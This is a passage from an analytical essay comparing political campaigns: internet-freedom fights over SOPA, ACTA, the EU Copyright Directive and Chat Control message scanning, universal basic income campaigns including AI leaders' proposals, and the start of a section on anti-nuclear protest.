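The Pirate Parties belonged to a wider movement for internet freedom that also included digital rights groups, programmers, academics and sometimes large technology companies. Between 2011 and 2026, that movement fought four major proposals in the United States and the European Union. It defeated two, lost on a third, and has weakened but not stopped the fourth, a plan to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material.

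| Proposal | Decisive vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SOPA and PIPA (US copyright bills) | None, because Senate leaders called off the vote due on January 24, 2012 | Sponsors shelved both bills |
| ACTA (international treaty) | European Parliament, July 2012: 39 for, 478 against, 165 abstentions | The treaty never took effect |
| EU Copyright Directive | European Parliament, March 2019: 348 for, 274 against, 36 abstentions | Became law |
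| EU message scanning | Still to come on the permanent law | Temporary rules allow voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until April 2028 |

### The American blackout

In 2011 members of Congress introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. Both bills targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films and music or counterfeit goods. American authorities could rarely reach the people who ran these sites, so the bills put duties on American companies. A court could order internet providers to block a site's address, search engines to remove links to it, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with it.

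Film studios, record companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and several unions backed the bills, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA unanimously in May 2011. Digital rights groups objected that blocking whole sites would remove lawful speech as well as pirated material, and engineers warned that interfering with the internet's address system would make it less secure. Fredriksson (2015), in *The Pirate Party and the Politics of Communication*, notes that Google and Mozilla joined the protests because they felt threatened by the restrictions and liabilities the bills could impose.

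On January 18, 2012, the English-language Wikipedia shut down for a day to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate companion bill, and thousands of other sites joined it. Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected more than 7 million signatures. By the news organization ProPublica's count, declared opponents in Congress rose from 31 to 101 in about a day. Two days after the blackout, the lawmakers leading the effort in both chambers gave up. Chris Dodd, a former senator who headed the film studios' lobby, said he could not remember another effort in four decades that had so much support and changed so dramatically. According to Fredriksson, "don't get SOPA'd" became a watchword in Washington.

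The bills were already in trouble before the blackout. A few days earlier, their sponsors had offered to drop or delay the address blocking, and the White House had said it would not support a bill that threatened free expression or security. Those concessions followed months of lobbying by technology companies and engineers. The blackout is probably why the bills were abandoned rather than amended. It depended on organizations that controlled some of the most visited pages in the world, and few other movements have allies who can reach most of a country's voters in one day.

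### Who defeated ACTA?

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty to coordinate action against counterfeit goods and copyright infringement. The EU, the United States, Japan and eight other countries negotiated it largely in secret. They dropped an early idea that internet providers might cut off repeat infringers, but the final text still encouraged providers to cooperate with copyright owners. Critics found this wording dangerously vague.

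The EU and 22 of its member states signed ACTA on January 26, 2012, eight days after the American blackout. The treaty then needed the consent of the European Parliament, which could accept or reject it but not amend it. The Parliament rejected it by a large margin in July. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

The timing strongly suggests that protests weakened support for the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) in Europe. In November 2010 the European Parliament narrowly passed a resolution welcoming the agreement, and the text hardly changed after that. Large protests began in Poland in January 2012, and on February 3 Prime Minister Donald Tusk suspended ratification. A week later, the day before coordinated marches across Europe, Germany postponed signing. Later that month the European Commission, which had negotiated the treaty for the EU,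 asked the EU's Court of Justice to review it.

The Pirates' two seats, out of more than 700, made no difference to the outcome of the ACTA vote. They more plausibly had influence in committee, where Amelia Andersdotter, one of the two Swedish Pirates, drafted the industry committee's opinion recommending rejection. But ACTA would almost certainly have failed even without her, since four other committees reached the same conclusion without a Pirate drafting their reports. The lead committee, on trade, followed the advice of David Martin of the British Labour Party.

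The Pirates may have had more influence by threatening to take votes from other parties. *Pirate politics between protest movement and the parliament* describes this as Rick Falkvinge's strategy from the start. He thought the party could not beat the lobbyists but could scare established parties into changing their agenda. Mattias Bjernemalm, an aide to Andersdotter, said in 2012 that the strategy had worked, because those parties began to treat copyright as an important issue once they had to compete with the Pirates. As an aide, he had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for Germany, where the Pirates were winning seats in state parliaments that spring. It can't explain Poland, where the government was the first to retreat and had no serious Pirate Party to fear, although Palikot's Movement had taken up the cause.

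The larger parties had their own reasons to vote no. Members had complained since 2010 that negotiators were withholding information from them, and the Parliament had never used the veto over trade agreements that the Lisbon Treaty had recently given it. They also gave up little by rejecting ACTA, since the Commission had always insisted that the treaty would not change EU law. But all this was already true in November 2010, when the Parliament welcomed the agreement. These reasons help explain the large margin, but the protests better explain why members changed their minds.

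Technology companies did much less against ACTA than against SOPA, probably because the negotiators had removed the provisions that worried them most. They helped indirectly by joining the SOPA blackout, which had just shown Europeans that a copyright measure with powerful backers could lose. The people who marched and the large parties that listened to them therefore deserve most of the credit for stopping ACTA, though the Pirates contributed expertise and an early warning.

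### A Pirate tries to write the law

The defeat of ACTA left European copyright law unchanged, but the Pirates wanted to loosen it. Their best chance came in 2014, when the European Parliament chose its only remaining Pirate, Felix Reda of Germany (then known as Julia Reda), to write its report on how the EU's 2001 copyright directive was working.

The 2001 directive let each country choose from a list of optional exceptions to copyright, so publishing a photograph of a modern building could be legal in one country and an infringement in another. Reda's draft, released in January 2015, would have made the exceptions mandatory throughout the EU. It also proposed letting libraries lend electronic books, letting researchers use software to analyze any text they could lawfully read, and shortening copyright from 70 to 50 years after an author's death.

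Other members submitted 556 amendments. Reda accepted compromises with the larger groups, and the call for a 50-year term was dropped. The legal affairs committee also inserted a passage against the free commercial use of photographs of public buildings, the opposite of what Reda had proposed. Although the movement was trying to change the law, its most visible success was blocking this passage, which the full Parliament removed after Wikipedia volunteers and photographers campaigned against it. Parliament adopted the report by 445 votes to 65 in July 2015.

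Reda's report was not binding, because only the European Commission can propose EU legislation. In 2016 the Commission proposed mandatory copyright exceptions for data mining by researchers, digital teaching and the preservation of cultural works, and these became law in 2019. The report may have helped, but universities and libraries wanted the same changes, and the Commission had announced some of its plans before the Parliament voted. The proposal left out a right to photograph public buildings and included two provisions that the internet-freedom movement spent the next three years fighting.

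### The Copyright Directive

The more controversial provision was Article 13, which became Article 17 in the final text. It made large platforms such as YouTube legally responsible for infringing material that their users uploaded, unless the platforms made their best efforts to license it and to keep out works that copyright owners had identified. A platform receiving millions of uploads could hardly comply without filters, although the article did not mention them. Article 11, later Article 15, let news publishers charge online services such as Google News for reusing their articles.

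Record companies, news publishers and many authors' and composers' societies supported the directive. They argued that YouTube earned a great deal from music and paid too little for it. Digital rights groups, Wikipedia's parent organization, many academics, YouTube performers and Google opposed it, mainly because automatic filters cannot reliably recognize a parody or a quotation.

Opponents of the EU copyright directive won the first important vote in July 2018, when the European Parliament declined, by 318 to 278, to open negotiations with national governments on its committee's text. Members revised the text and approved it by a comfortable majority in September. By March 2019 an online petition against the directive had gathered about 5 million signatures, and on March 23 more than 100,000 people marched in Germany. Parliament nevertheless passed the directive three days later.

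The campaign against Article 13 came closer to succeeding than the final vote margin would indicate. Before members of the Parliament could vote on deleting the article, they had to agree to consider amendments, and they refused by 317 to 312. Ten members said afterward that they had meant to vote the other way. The Parliament corrected their votes in its records, but under its rules the corrections could not change the result. Even if members had agreed to consider amendments, Article 13 might have survived the separate vote on deleting it.

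The campaign did change the law's contents. The directive exempts nonprofit encyclopedias and open-source software sites, places lighter duties on small new platforms, and protects quotation and parody. Germany's 2021 law applying the directive generally prevents automatic blocking of very short excerpts, such as 15 seconds of a film. When Poland challenged Article 17, the Court of Justice upheld it in 2022 on the condition that filters can adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

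### Why 2019 ended differently from 2012

Google's reputation differed between the American and European fights. Industry was divided in both, so having a rich ally cannot explain the different outcomes. In 2012 American legislators saw Google as a popular domestic success, but by 2019 many European politicians saw it as a foreign monopoly, and supporters of the directive could present the law as protection for European artists and newspapers. Some dismissed the many emails from voters as Google's work, the same charge of astroturfing that Anton Leicht fears the AI safety movement could face. In February 2019 the European Commission published an article that likened the directive's critics to a mob, then withdrew it.

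The timing of the protests also mattered. The blackout came before either chamber of Congress had voted, when legislators could still easily change sides. The largest marches against the directive came after more than two years of bargaining, when the Parliament and the governments had already agreed on a final text. But the campaign against ACTA succeeded even though its protests peaked after the EU had signed.

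A more important difference was what lawmakers would lose by rejecting the proposal. If Congress dropped SOPA or the European Parliament refused ACTA, existing law continued. Rejecting the 2019 copyright directive would also have left existing law in place, but members would have lost a whole package, including the exceptions for research and teaching and new rights for authors to fair pay. A European election was two months away, so a new Parliament would have had to take up any later proposal. Most opponents wanted to remove one or two articles and keep the rest, which is why their five-vote defeat on whether to allow amendments hurt them so badly.

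### Scanning private messages

The dispute over message scanning is a better test of how much the default outcome matters, because in 2026 the European Parliament voted twice on similar rules under different procedures.

EU privacy law generally stops messaging companies from inspecting private communications. Since 2021 a temporary exemption has let them scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. In 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law, widely known as Chat Control, that would let authorities order a service to scan messages, including those with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. A company can scan encrypted messages of this kind only on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption.

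Digital rights groups, cryptographers and lawyers' associations oppose the plan, as does Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate member of the European Parliament. Child protection groups, many national governments and the center-right European People's Party want broad powers to scan. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection group, says the technology for matching known abuse images is effective and protects privacy. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) also reports that Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organizations had found on TikTok.

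The opponents made progress on the permanent law. In 2023 the Parliament took the position that authorities should be able to order scanning only as a last resort and only when they reasonably suspected particular users or groups, and that encrypted messages should be excluded. In October 2025, after a mass email campaign, the German government said it opposed scanning people who were not under suspicion. That November, national governments, acting through the Council of the EU, dropped the explicit duty to scan from their version of the law, as Tsai (2025) records in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

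That concession also divided the opposition. Euronews (2025) reported that large technology companies broadly welcomed the new text, while Breyer called it "a Trojan Horse" because it would make voluntary mass scanning permanent. Google, Meta and Microsoft already scan voluntarily, so a law that allowed scanning without requiring it suited them. Campaigners who opposed any scanning of people not under suspicion lost some of their richest potential allies.

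The temporary exemption was due to expire on April 3, 2026. The Parliament was willing to extend it in a narrower form, but talks with the Council failed. On March 26 members rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). A large majority had backed an extension two weeks earlier, so some members may have voted no because they thought the text had become too weak. The exemption lapsed because legislators failed to agree, which is the easiest way for a campaign to block a measure.

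The Council then returned the proposal to the Parliament for a second reading, at which the rules would stand unless an absolute majority of all members, not just of those voting, rejected them. On July 9, 314 members voted to reject the rules and 276 to keep them. Rejection required 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026), so the rules survived. A majority of similar size had ended the exemption in March, when it would lapse unless the Parliament acted.

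The opponents won a concession when the Parliament amended the rules to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The governments accepted the exclusion on July 23. France complained in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) that it was very broad, but agreed to it so that companies could resume reporting abuse. The new exemption runs until April 3, 2028.

Negotiators have still not agreed on the permanent law. At least nine governments want to let companies search voluntarily for known abuse images, new images and grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific suspects, with a judge's approval. After a sixth round of talks in September, the Council presidency said it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's approach for private messages, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). Ireland,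 which holds the presidency, has reportedly considered bypassing the Parliament's negotiators (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

Even the protection for encryption is uncertain. The negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to exclude encrypted messages. But Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a leaked Irish proposal would delete the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on people's phones. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the plans. National ambassadors met on December 2, and negotiators hope to finish on December 8. If they fail, the temporary rules continue until 2028.

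### Do blocking wins last?

The defeat of ACTA is the most durable of these victories. In 2012, a leaked draft of the EU's trade agreement with Canada reused some of ACTA's wording, but negotiators removed the most disputed internet provisions. Reviving ACTA would have required about a dozen parties to reopen a deal that had embarrassed several of them.

Members of Congress later revived parts of SOPA. In December 2020 Congress used a huge spending bill to make it a felony to run a large commercial service for illegal streaming, a narrower version of an idea in SOPA. In 2025 members of both chambers introduced bills to let courts order the blocking of foreign piracy sites. The House sponsor, Zoe Lofgren, had been one of SOPA's leading opponents. The blackout kept site blocking out of federal law for well over a decade but did not end demand for it.

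The EU's scanning rules lapsed for less than four months. Companies had already built scanning systems and police were used to receiving their reports, so supporters of the rules could describe the lapse as the loss of an existing protection for children. ACTA and SOPA never took effect, so no one had come to rely on them. A movement that hopes to permanently block a technology or a power probably has a better chance before anyone starts using it.

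Proposals also return because their supporters have permanent organizations. Record companies and interior ministries employ people to work on the same issue every year, while the millions who sign a petition soon turn to other things. Digital rights groups keep small staffs to continue the work, but they can't mobilize the public for every committee meeting.

Proposals that return are often milder, though. The 2020 streaming law targeted commercial operators, not ordinary users, and the 2026 scanning rules exempted encrypted messages, which the Council's version had not. Earlier protest was probably one reason in both cases, since drafters knew which provisions had caused trouble. Such concessions can be as fragile as the earlier victories. The leaked Irish proposal appeared only four months after the governments had accepted the encryption exemption.

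## What universal basic income campaigns have achieved

No large country pays its people a universal basic income (UBI). UBI campaigners need legislators to pass a program and fund it every year, whereas internet-freedom campaigners mostly wanted legislators to reject proposals. The United States came fairly close to adopting a national income guarantee around 1970, but the plan covered only families with children and had little to do with automation.

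### How automation entered the argument

In March 1964 a group of scientists, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The group included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, an autoworker from Detroit. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with very little labor. But most people could buy those goods only with wages, so as machines replaced workers, poverty would grow and factories would sit idle. The committee proposed giving every person and family an adequate income "as a matter of right".

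The signers wanted more automation, with government licensing to control its pace where it caused hardship, so they mainly demanded compensation. A White House lawyer thanked them and pointed to the administration's war on poverty and its planned commission on automation. That commission later recommended an income guarantee too.

The memorandum's forecast soon looked wrong. It described unemployment of at least 5.5 percent as a sign of permanent exclusion and predicted that jobs would become harder to create each year, but within two years unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent.

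Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held office, revived the argument when he ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. He warned on his campaign website that a third of American workers could lose their jobs to new technology within 12 years (Yang 2020, *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*). He proposed paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month. He raised more than $16 million in the last quarter of 2019, more than all but four of his rivals (Burnett and Riccardi 2020, *Andrew Yang and Michael Bennet drop out of 2020 presidential race*). But he finished eighth in the New Hampshire primary with less than 3 percent of the vote, and he withdrew in February 2020 without winning a delegate.

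The local magazine Little Village reported that Yang told voters in Iowa he was running to promote an idea, so votes may be the wrong measure of his campaign. Six weeks after he withdrew, Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 for most adults. Congress might have done so without his campaign, because the pandemic had just closed much of the economy and Congress had also sent out checks in the recession of 2008.

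The most prominent people now making the automation argument run AI companies. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a UBI may be necessary if AI permanently reduces demand for labor, and suggests funding it with taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income". Sam Altman of OpenAI was once a leading supporter of cash payments, but he no longer thinks they are enough on their own and wants citizens to own a share of AI's wealth (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*).

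These endorsements commit the companies to very little for now. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes a framework from Anthropic with separate proposals for unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The framework includes basic income only at the "unprecedented" level, and unemployment was 4.3 percent at the time.

Campaigners have welcomed the attention. In *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) cites 87,000 US job cuts attributed to AI between January and May 2026. American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so AI accounted for about 1 percent of the cuts over those five months. Employers may not report every case, but people who campaign on automation are still asking voters to act mainly on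 a forecast, as the signers did in 1964.

### Nixon's near miss

President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan in August 1969. It would have replaced the main cash welfare program for families with a federal payment to all poor families with children, including those with working parents. A family of four with no other income would have received $1,600 a year.

A family could earn $720 without losing any of the payment, and each further dollar reduced it by 50 cents. A family earning $2,000 would have lost $640 of the payment and received the remaining $960, for a total income of $2,960. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Early Groundwork for Entitlement Reforms* notes that the payment ended at earnings of $3,920. Economists call this design a negative income tax, because people below a certain income receive money from the tax system. Milton Friedman, a conservative economist,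 had popularized it as a replacement for most other welfare programs.

The plan passed the House of Representatives in April 1970, by 243 votes to 155. In *Guaranteed Income*, Guerra-Pujol (2020) gives much of the credit to Wilbur Mills, the Democratic chairman of the committee that had approved it by 21 to 3. In the Senate, the bill went to a committee whose chairman, Russell Long, opposed it. Conservatives thought it cost too much and would discourage work, while many liberals thought the payment was far too low. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, wanted $5,500 for a family of four and campaigned against the bill.

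Guerra-Pujol believes that the full Senate would have passed the plan, but the Senate never got to vote on it. A revised version offered a family of four $2,400, partly in place of food stamps. In June 1971 the House voted 234 to 187 against removing the plan from a larger welfare bill, but the Senate committee rejected it again and Nixon gave up on it in 1972. According to Yang's website, the plan failed because of Democrats who wanted a higher payment. Those Democrats contributed to its defeat, but they could not have stopped it without the conservatives' opposition.

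Automation had little to do with Nixon's welfare plan. In *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs*, Nixon (1969) presented it as a replacement for a failed welfare system and part of a wider transfer of power from Washington to the states, and he denied that it was a guaranteed income. More than 1,200 economists had called for income guarantees in 1968, which helped make the idea respectable, but the argument for the plan did not depend on computers. The plan also owed little to a mass movement, since the best-organized group of poor people fought it. It is therefore weak evidence of what a campaign about technology can achieve.

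Congress did enact other parts of the larger bill. In October 1972 it created Supplemental Security Income, a federal minimum income for poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled. In 1975 it introduced the earned income tax credit, which supplements low wages. Both programs still exist, and both serve groups that many legislators had found easier to support than unemployed parents.

### What happened when people voted

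Switzerland held the first national vote on a UBI in June 2016, after campaigners had collected more than 125,000 valid signatures. They argued that an unconditional income would let everyone live with dignity and take part in public life, and many of them also worried about the future of jobs. The government replied that fewer people might work and that the payments would require large tax increases or spending cuts. According to the Swiss government's *“Unconditional basic income” popular initiative*, the proposal left the amount and the source of money to Parliament. Social Europe reports that the campaign's website suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children.

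In Switzerland's 2016 referendum on basic income, 23.1 percent of voters said yes, and all 26 cantons voted no. Daniel Haeni, one of the campaign's leaders, had expected about 15 percent and was delighted with the result, according to Fortune (2016). In Swissinfo's *Basic income plan clearly rejected by Swiss voters*, the political scientist Claude Longchamp says the campaigners failed to offer a convincing way to pay for the scheme but did start a broad debate.

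A vote in Oregon suggests that the Swiss campaigners would have lost even with a funding plan. Measure 118, on the state's ballot in November 2024, would have paid every resident an estimated $1,600 a year from a new tax on large companies' sales. About 78 percent voted no, close to the Swiss result. Opponents, including the Democratic governor, Tina Kotek, warned that the measure would damage the state budget. Specifying a tax answered one objection, but it also gave the companies that would pay the tax a reason to fund the opposition.

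The proposal in Hamburg, Germany, was much smaller. In an October 2025 referendum, voters there rejected a three-year trial for 2,000 randomly chosen residents. Basic Income Today's *Voters in Hamburg, Germany decline to experiment with basic income by referendum* gives the payment as €1,346 a month plus health insurance, with other income deducted. An earlier version had ended in court in 2023. The "no" campaign included business groups. *Überparteilicher Wahlaufruf*, an appeal by the north German employers' association AGA, argued that paying people to work less made no sense during a labor shortage, and that the trial would be a waste because a city had no power to introduce a basic income.

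Hamburg voters rejected the basic income trial by 62.7 percent to 37.3 percent. On the same day, and on almost identical turnout, they approved a stricter climate law with 53.2 percent in favor, according to Statistikamt Nord's *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Volksentscheide "Hamburg testet Grundeinkommen" und "Hamburger Zukunftsentscheid" am 12.10.2025* (2025). The employers' association had opposed both measures, so the trial's defeat was not just a general refusal to try something ambitious.

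UBI campaigners have also had trouble collecting signatures across Europe. The European Commission must respond to a European citizens' initiative if a million people sign it, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, but the EU does not have to pass a law. An initiative for UBI collected about 285,000 signatures in 2013–14. Another, which ran from 2020 to 2022 with extra time because of the pandemic, collected just under 300,000.

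Parties devoted to basic income have also had little success. Germany's Basic Income Alliance won 0.2 percent in the 2017 federal election. South Korea's Basic Income Party has a seat in the national legislature, but won it on a joint list with a much larger party.

### Why the cost is so hard to overcome

At its simplest, the net cost of a universal basic income is the number of recipients multiplied by the payment, minus the benefits it replaces and the new taxes that fund it. Yang's campaign published its own estimates for his plan, which would have paid each American adult $12,000 a year. The Center for Public Integrity counted about 253.2 million adults.

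| Yang's plan | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Payments: 253.2 million × $12,000 | 3,038 |
| Less existing benefits replaced | 500 to 600 |
| Less savings on health care, prisons and homelessness | 100 to 200 |
| Less a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT) | 800 |
| **Still to find** | **1,438 to 1,638** |
| Less taxes from faster economic growth | 800 to 900 |
| **Left for taxes on top earners, finance and carbon** | **538 to 838** |

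The total is somewhat too high because it includes noncitizen adults, whom Yang's plan left out. But several of the deductions are also too high. Disabled veterans, for example, would have kept their existing benefits on top of the payment, so the government could not have saved all of that spending.

The growth estimate is the weakest. A Roosevelt Institute study projected an economy 12 to 13 percent larger if the government borrowed the money for the payments. When the study assumed that taxes on households would fund them instead, most or all of the extra growth disappeared. Yang planned to use taxes. Without the growth, the government would have had to find roughly another $1.5 trillion a year, not far below the $1.7 trillion that the federal income tax on individuals raised in 2019.

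Campaigners object that totals like these are misleading, because most people would pay some of the money back. If shops passed the whole VAT on to customers, someone who spent $30,000 a year on taxed goods would pay $3,000 in tax and come out $9,000 ahead. Someone who spent $120,000 would pay as much in tax as they received, and people who spent more than that would lose money. The amount that moves from richer to poorer people is far less than $3 trillion.

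This is correct, but legislators would still have to vote for the full tax increase, and voters would notice the tax at least as much as the payment. Some poor people might also gain little. A person who gave up $10,000 in benefits for the $12,000 payment would be only $2,000 better off, and the tax on $20,000 of spending would cancel that gain.

A payment that shrinks as income rises, like Nixon's, can give poor people the same help as a universal payment with a much smaller budget, but they keep less of each extra dollar they earn. Finance ministers usually find that drawback easier to accept than a larger budget.

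### Trials

A trial costs far less than a national program, and a government can approve one without deciding whether it wants a UBI. Finland ran the best-known national experiment in 2017 and 2018. It paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58, who kept the money if they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than a comparison group. The government tightened the rules on unemployment benefits in 2018, which affected the comparison group more and may explain part of the difference. In a survey, recipients also reported less stress and more trust in other people, although fewer than a third of those contacted responded.

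Finland's center-right government hoped mainly that its basic income experiment would get more people into work. Some researchers wanted to extend the experiment to people with jobs, but the government did not do so and let the payments end on schedule.

The largest American study of basic income was run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped found and fund. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Results published in 2024 showed that people who received the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower. They spent more on food, rent, transport and helping other people. They had less stress and better mental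 health in the first year, but these effects then faded.

Mureithi answers the worry that cash payments discourage work by citing Alaska's annual dividend and a trial in Stockton, California, which gave 125 residents $500 a month starting in 2019. In Stockton, full-time employment rose faster among recipients than in the comparison group. The much larger OpenResearch study deserves more weight. It suggests that people work less when they receive cash, though the drop is much smaller than opponents tend to predict. No trial of this kind can show what would happen if everyone received the money and paid the taxes for it.

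So far no trial has led to a permanent universal program. The usual result resembles what Gamson called co-optation, although the participants receive money for a few years.

More than a hundred American cities and counties have tried some form of cash payment since 2020, when Michael Tubbs, the mayor who started Stockton's program, founded Mayors for a Guaranteed Income. Federal pandemic aid funded many of these programs. Most paid only people with low incomes, and their sponsors usually talked about poverty and race rather than automation. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, used $42 million in federal money to pay 3,250 residents $500 a month for two years. In November 2025 the county set aside $7.5 million of its own money to continue the program, again for a limited group.

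The trials also produced organized opposition. Arkansas banned local guaranteed-income programs in 2023, and Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota followed in 2024. Republicans controlled all four legislatures, and a conservative think tank, the Foundation for Government Accountability, lobbied for such bans. Each ban stops every city in the state from running the kind of local program that UBI supporters had spent years building to persuade national politicians. In Texas, the state attorney general sued to stop Harris County, which includes Houston, from paying about 1,900 poor households $500 a month, and in 2024 the Texas Supreme Court blocked the payments while the case continued.

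### Payments to everyone and payments to a group

Journalists often call any unconditional payment a basic income, which makes the policy look more widespread than it is. The programs below differ in whom they pay.

| Place | Who receives it | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Nearly every resident, including children | Varies; $1,000 for 2025 | Annual since 1982 |
| Marshall Islands | Every resident citizen | About $200 every three months | Began in November 2025 |
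| South Korea | Every resident of ten rural counties | 150,000 won (about $100) a month | Trial, 2026–27 |
| Ireland | 2,000 artists | €325 a week | Permanent scheme after a trial |
| Cook County, Illinois | Some residents with low incomes | $500 a month in the trial | Continuing with county money |

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has supported basic income for longer than almost any other national leader. As governor of Gyeonggi, the country's most populous province, he introduced a payment for all 24-year-olds in 2019. He promised a national basic income in his unsuccessful 2022 presidential campaign, but said much less about it when he ran again and won in 2025. His government has since chosen ten counties for a two-year trial that pays people in vouchers they must spend locally. Everyone in those counties qualifies, which makes the trial closer to a UBI than most, but its main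 purpose is to slow rural decline. Lee has also suggested that the public could own part of a future Korean AI company and share its profits.

In Ireland, the parties that formed a government in 2020 promised to test a universal basic income (UBI). The trial that began in 2022 was limited to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, chosen by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. In February 2026 the government announced a permanent successor with the same number of places and payments lasting three years. Arts organizations had lobbied for the scheme after the pandemic closed theaters and concert halls. They deserve more credit for it than UBI campaigners do, although the coalition's promise may have made the scheme easier to propose.

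### Universal demands, targeted results

This record mostly suggests that UBI campaigns change debate more than law, and that the resulting laws help particular groups. Brazil, for example, enacted a law in 2004 giving every resident a right to a basic income, to be introduced in stages beginning with the poorest. More than twenty years later, it has Bolsa Família, a large program for poor families, but still no universal payment.

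It is easy to give the campaigns too much credit for the targeted programs. Bolsa Família was already running when Brazil's basic income law passed, and the American tax credit appealed to politicians partly because, unlike a UBI, it required people to work. The campaigns' effect on public debate is even harder to determine. Interest in basic income rose after 2016, but so did anxiety about automation, and each may have increased the other.

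Campaigners reply that a large reform usually loses several times before it wins. Swiss history offers some support for this, as Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections in 1959, then approved it by about the same margin in 1971. Campaigners also argue that a payment to everyone carries no stigma and is harder to abolish. A 1999 vote in Alaska is evidence that such a payment is hard to abolish. About 83 percent of voters rejected a proposal that would have threatened their dividends by spending some of the oil fund's earnings on government services.

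Campaigners' newest argument is that AI will create both the need for a basic income and the money to fund it. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) makes much the same case as the 1964 memorandum, that if fewer people earn wages, businesses will lose customers unless people receive income in another way. Amodei expects rapid growth to create a tax base large enough to share. If AI did raise output that much, Yang's $1.5 trillion shortfall would be far easier to cover. But growth alone does not create support for higher taxes, and survey results are mixed on whether workers who fear automation want more redistribution.

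Some campaigners have already narrowed the demand from a universal program to a targeted one. Mureithi describes a proposal for an "automation dividend", which would tax AI's productivity gains to provide an income floor for workers whom the technology displaces. The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would be closer to a universal income. Alaska and the Marshall Islands both pay everyone from investment funds, so neither has to raise taxes each year to cover the payments. However, Alaska filled its fund with revenue from oil on land the state already owned, and the Marshall Islands' money came largely from the United States. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a government would first have to tax the companies, buy shares in them or persuade them to give shares away.

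## How movements restricted nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops wanted governments to stop a technology, which is usually easier than getting them to pay everyone an income. But the industries they opposed were profitable, and governments had promoted them for years. Even so, Austria built a nuclear power station and never switched it on, the European Union approved no new GM crops for more than five years, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. These examples are among the strongest support for the claim that protest can restrain a profitable technology.

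### Why anti-nuclear protest worked in some countries

In the early 1970s France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany all had ambitious nuclear programs, backed by similar alliances of companies and officials. By the mid-1980s France was still expanding its program, while the other three had retreated. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the four in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) and attributed much of the difference to their political institutions.

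Kitschelt's explanation has two parts, as Honda describes in *Political Process Approach* (1997). The first is how easily new groups can get a hearing. They get one more easily where there are many parties, the legislature is independent of the government, and a wide range of interest groups can reach officials and build coalitions. The second is the state's capacity to carry out its policies, which is greater where administration is centralized, the government has more control over the economy, and courts are less independent.

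| | Open to new groups | Closed to new groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong capacity** | Sweden: protesters work through the system and win policy changes | France: protesters turn to confrontation and win little |
| **Weak capacity** | United States: protesters work through the system and gain access, but little new policy | West Germany: protesters turn to confrontation and gain little access or new policy |

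Opponents of nuclear power who couldn't win a new policy could still obstruct the existing one if the government had trouble carrying it out. This was the case in the United States and West Germany, where lawsuits, hearings and local resistance could delay reactors for years. France had a centralized state and a national electricity company, which left protesters few places to intervene. Kitschelt also expected political systems that were closed to protesters' demands to push them toward changing the system itself, for example by founding Green parties.

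Kitschelt considered the rival theory that governments protect nuclear power when their other energy companies are weak. The theory fits France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power. Dependence on imported energy doesn't explain the contrast between France and West Germany very well either, since France imported 75 percent of its energy and West Germany 58 percent, according to Resources' *The nuclear power controversy in Western Europe*.

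Honda's review also covers Kitschelt's critics, who found the theory too static. Institutions change slowly, so they cannot easily explain why a movement grows or why a party changes its position. Four countries are also too few to separate the effect of institutions from other causes.

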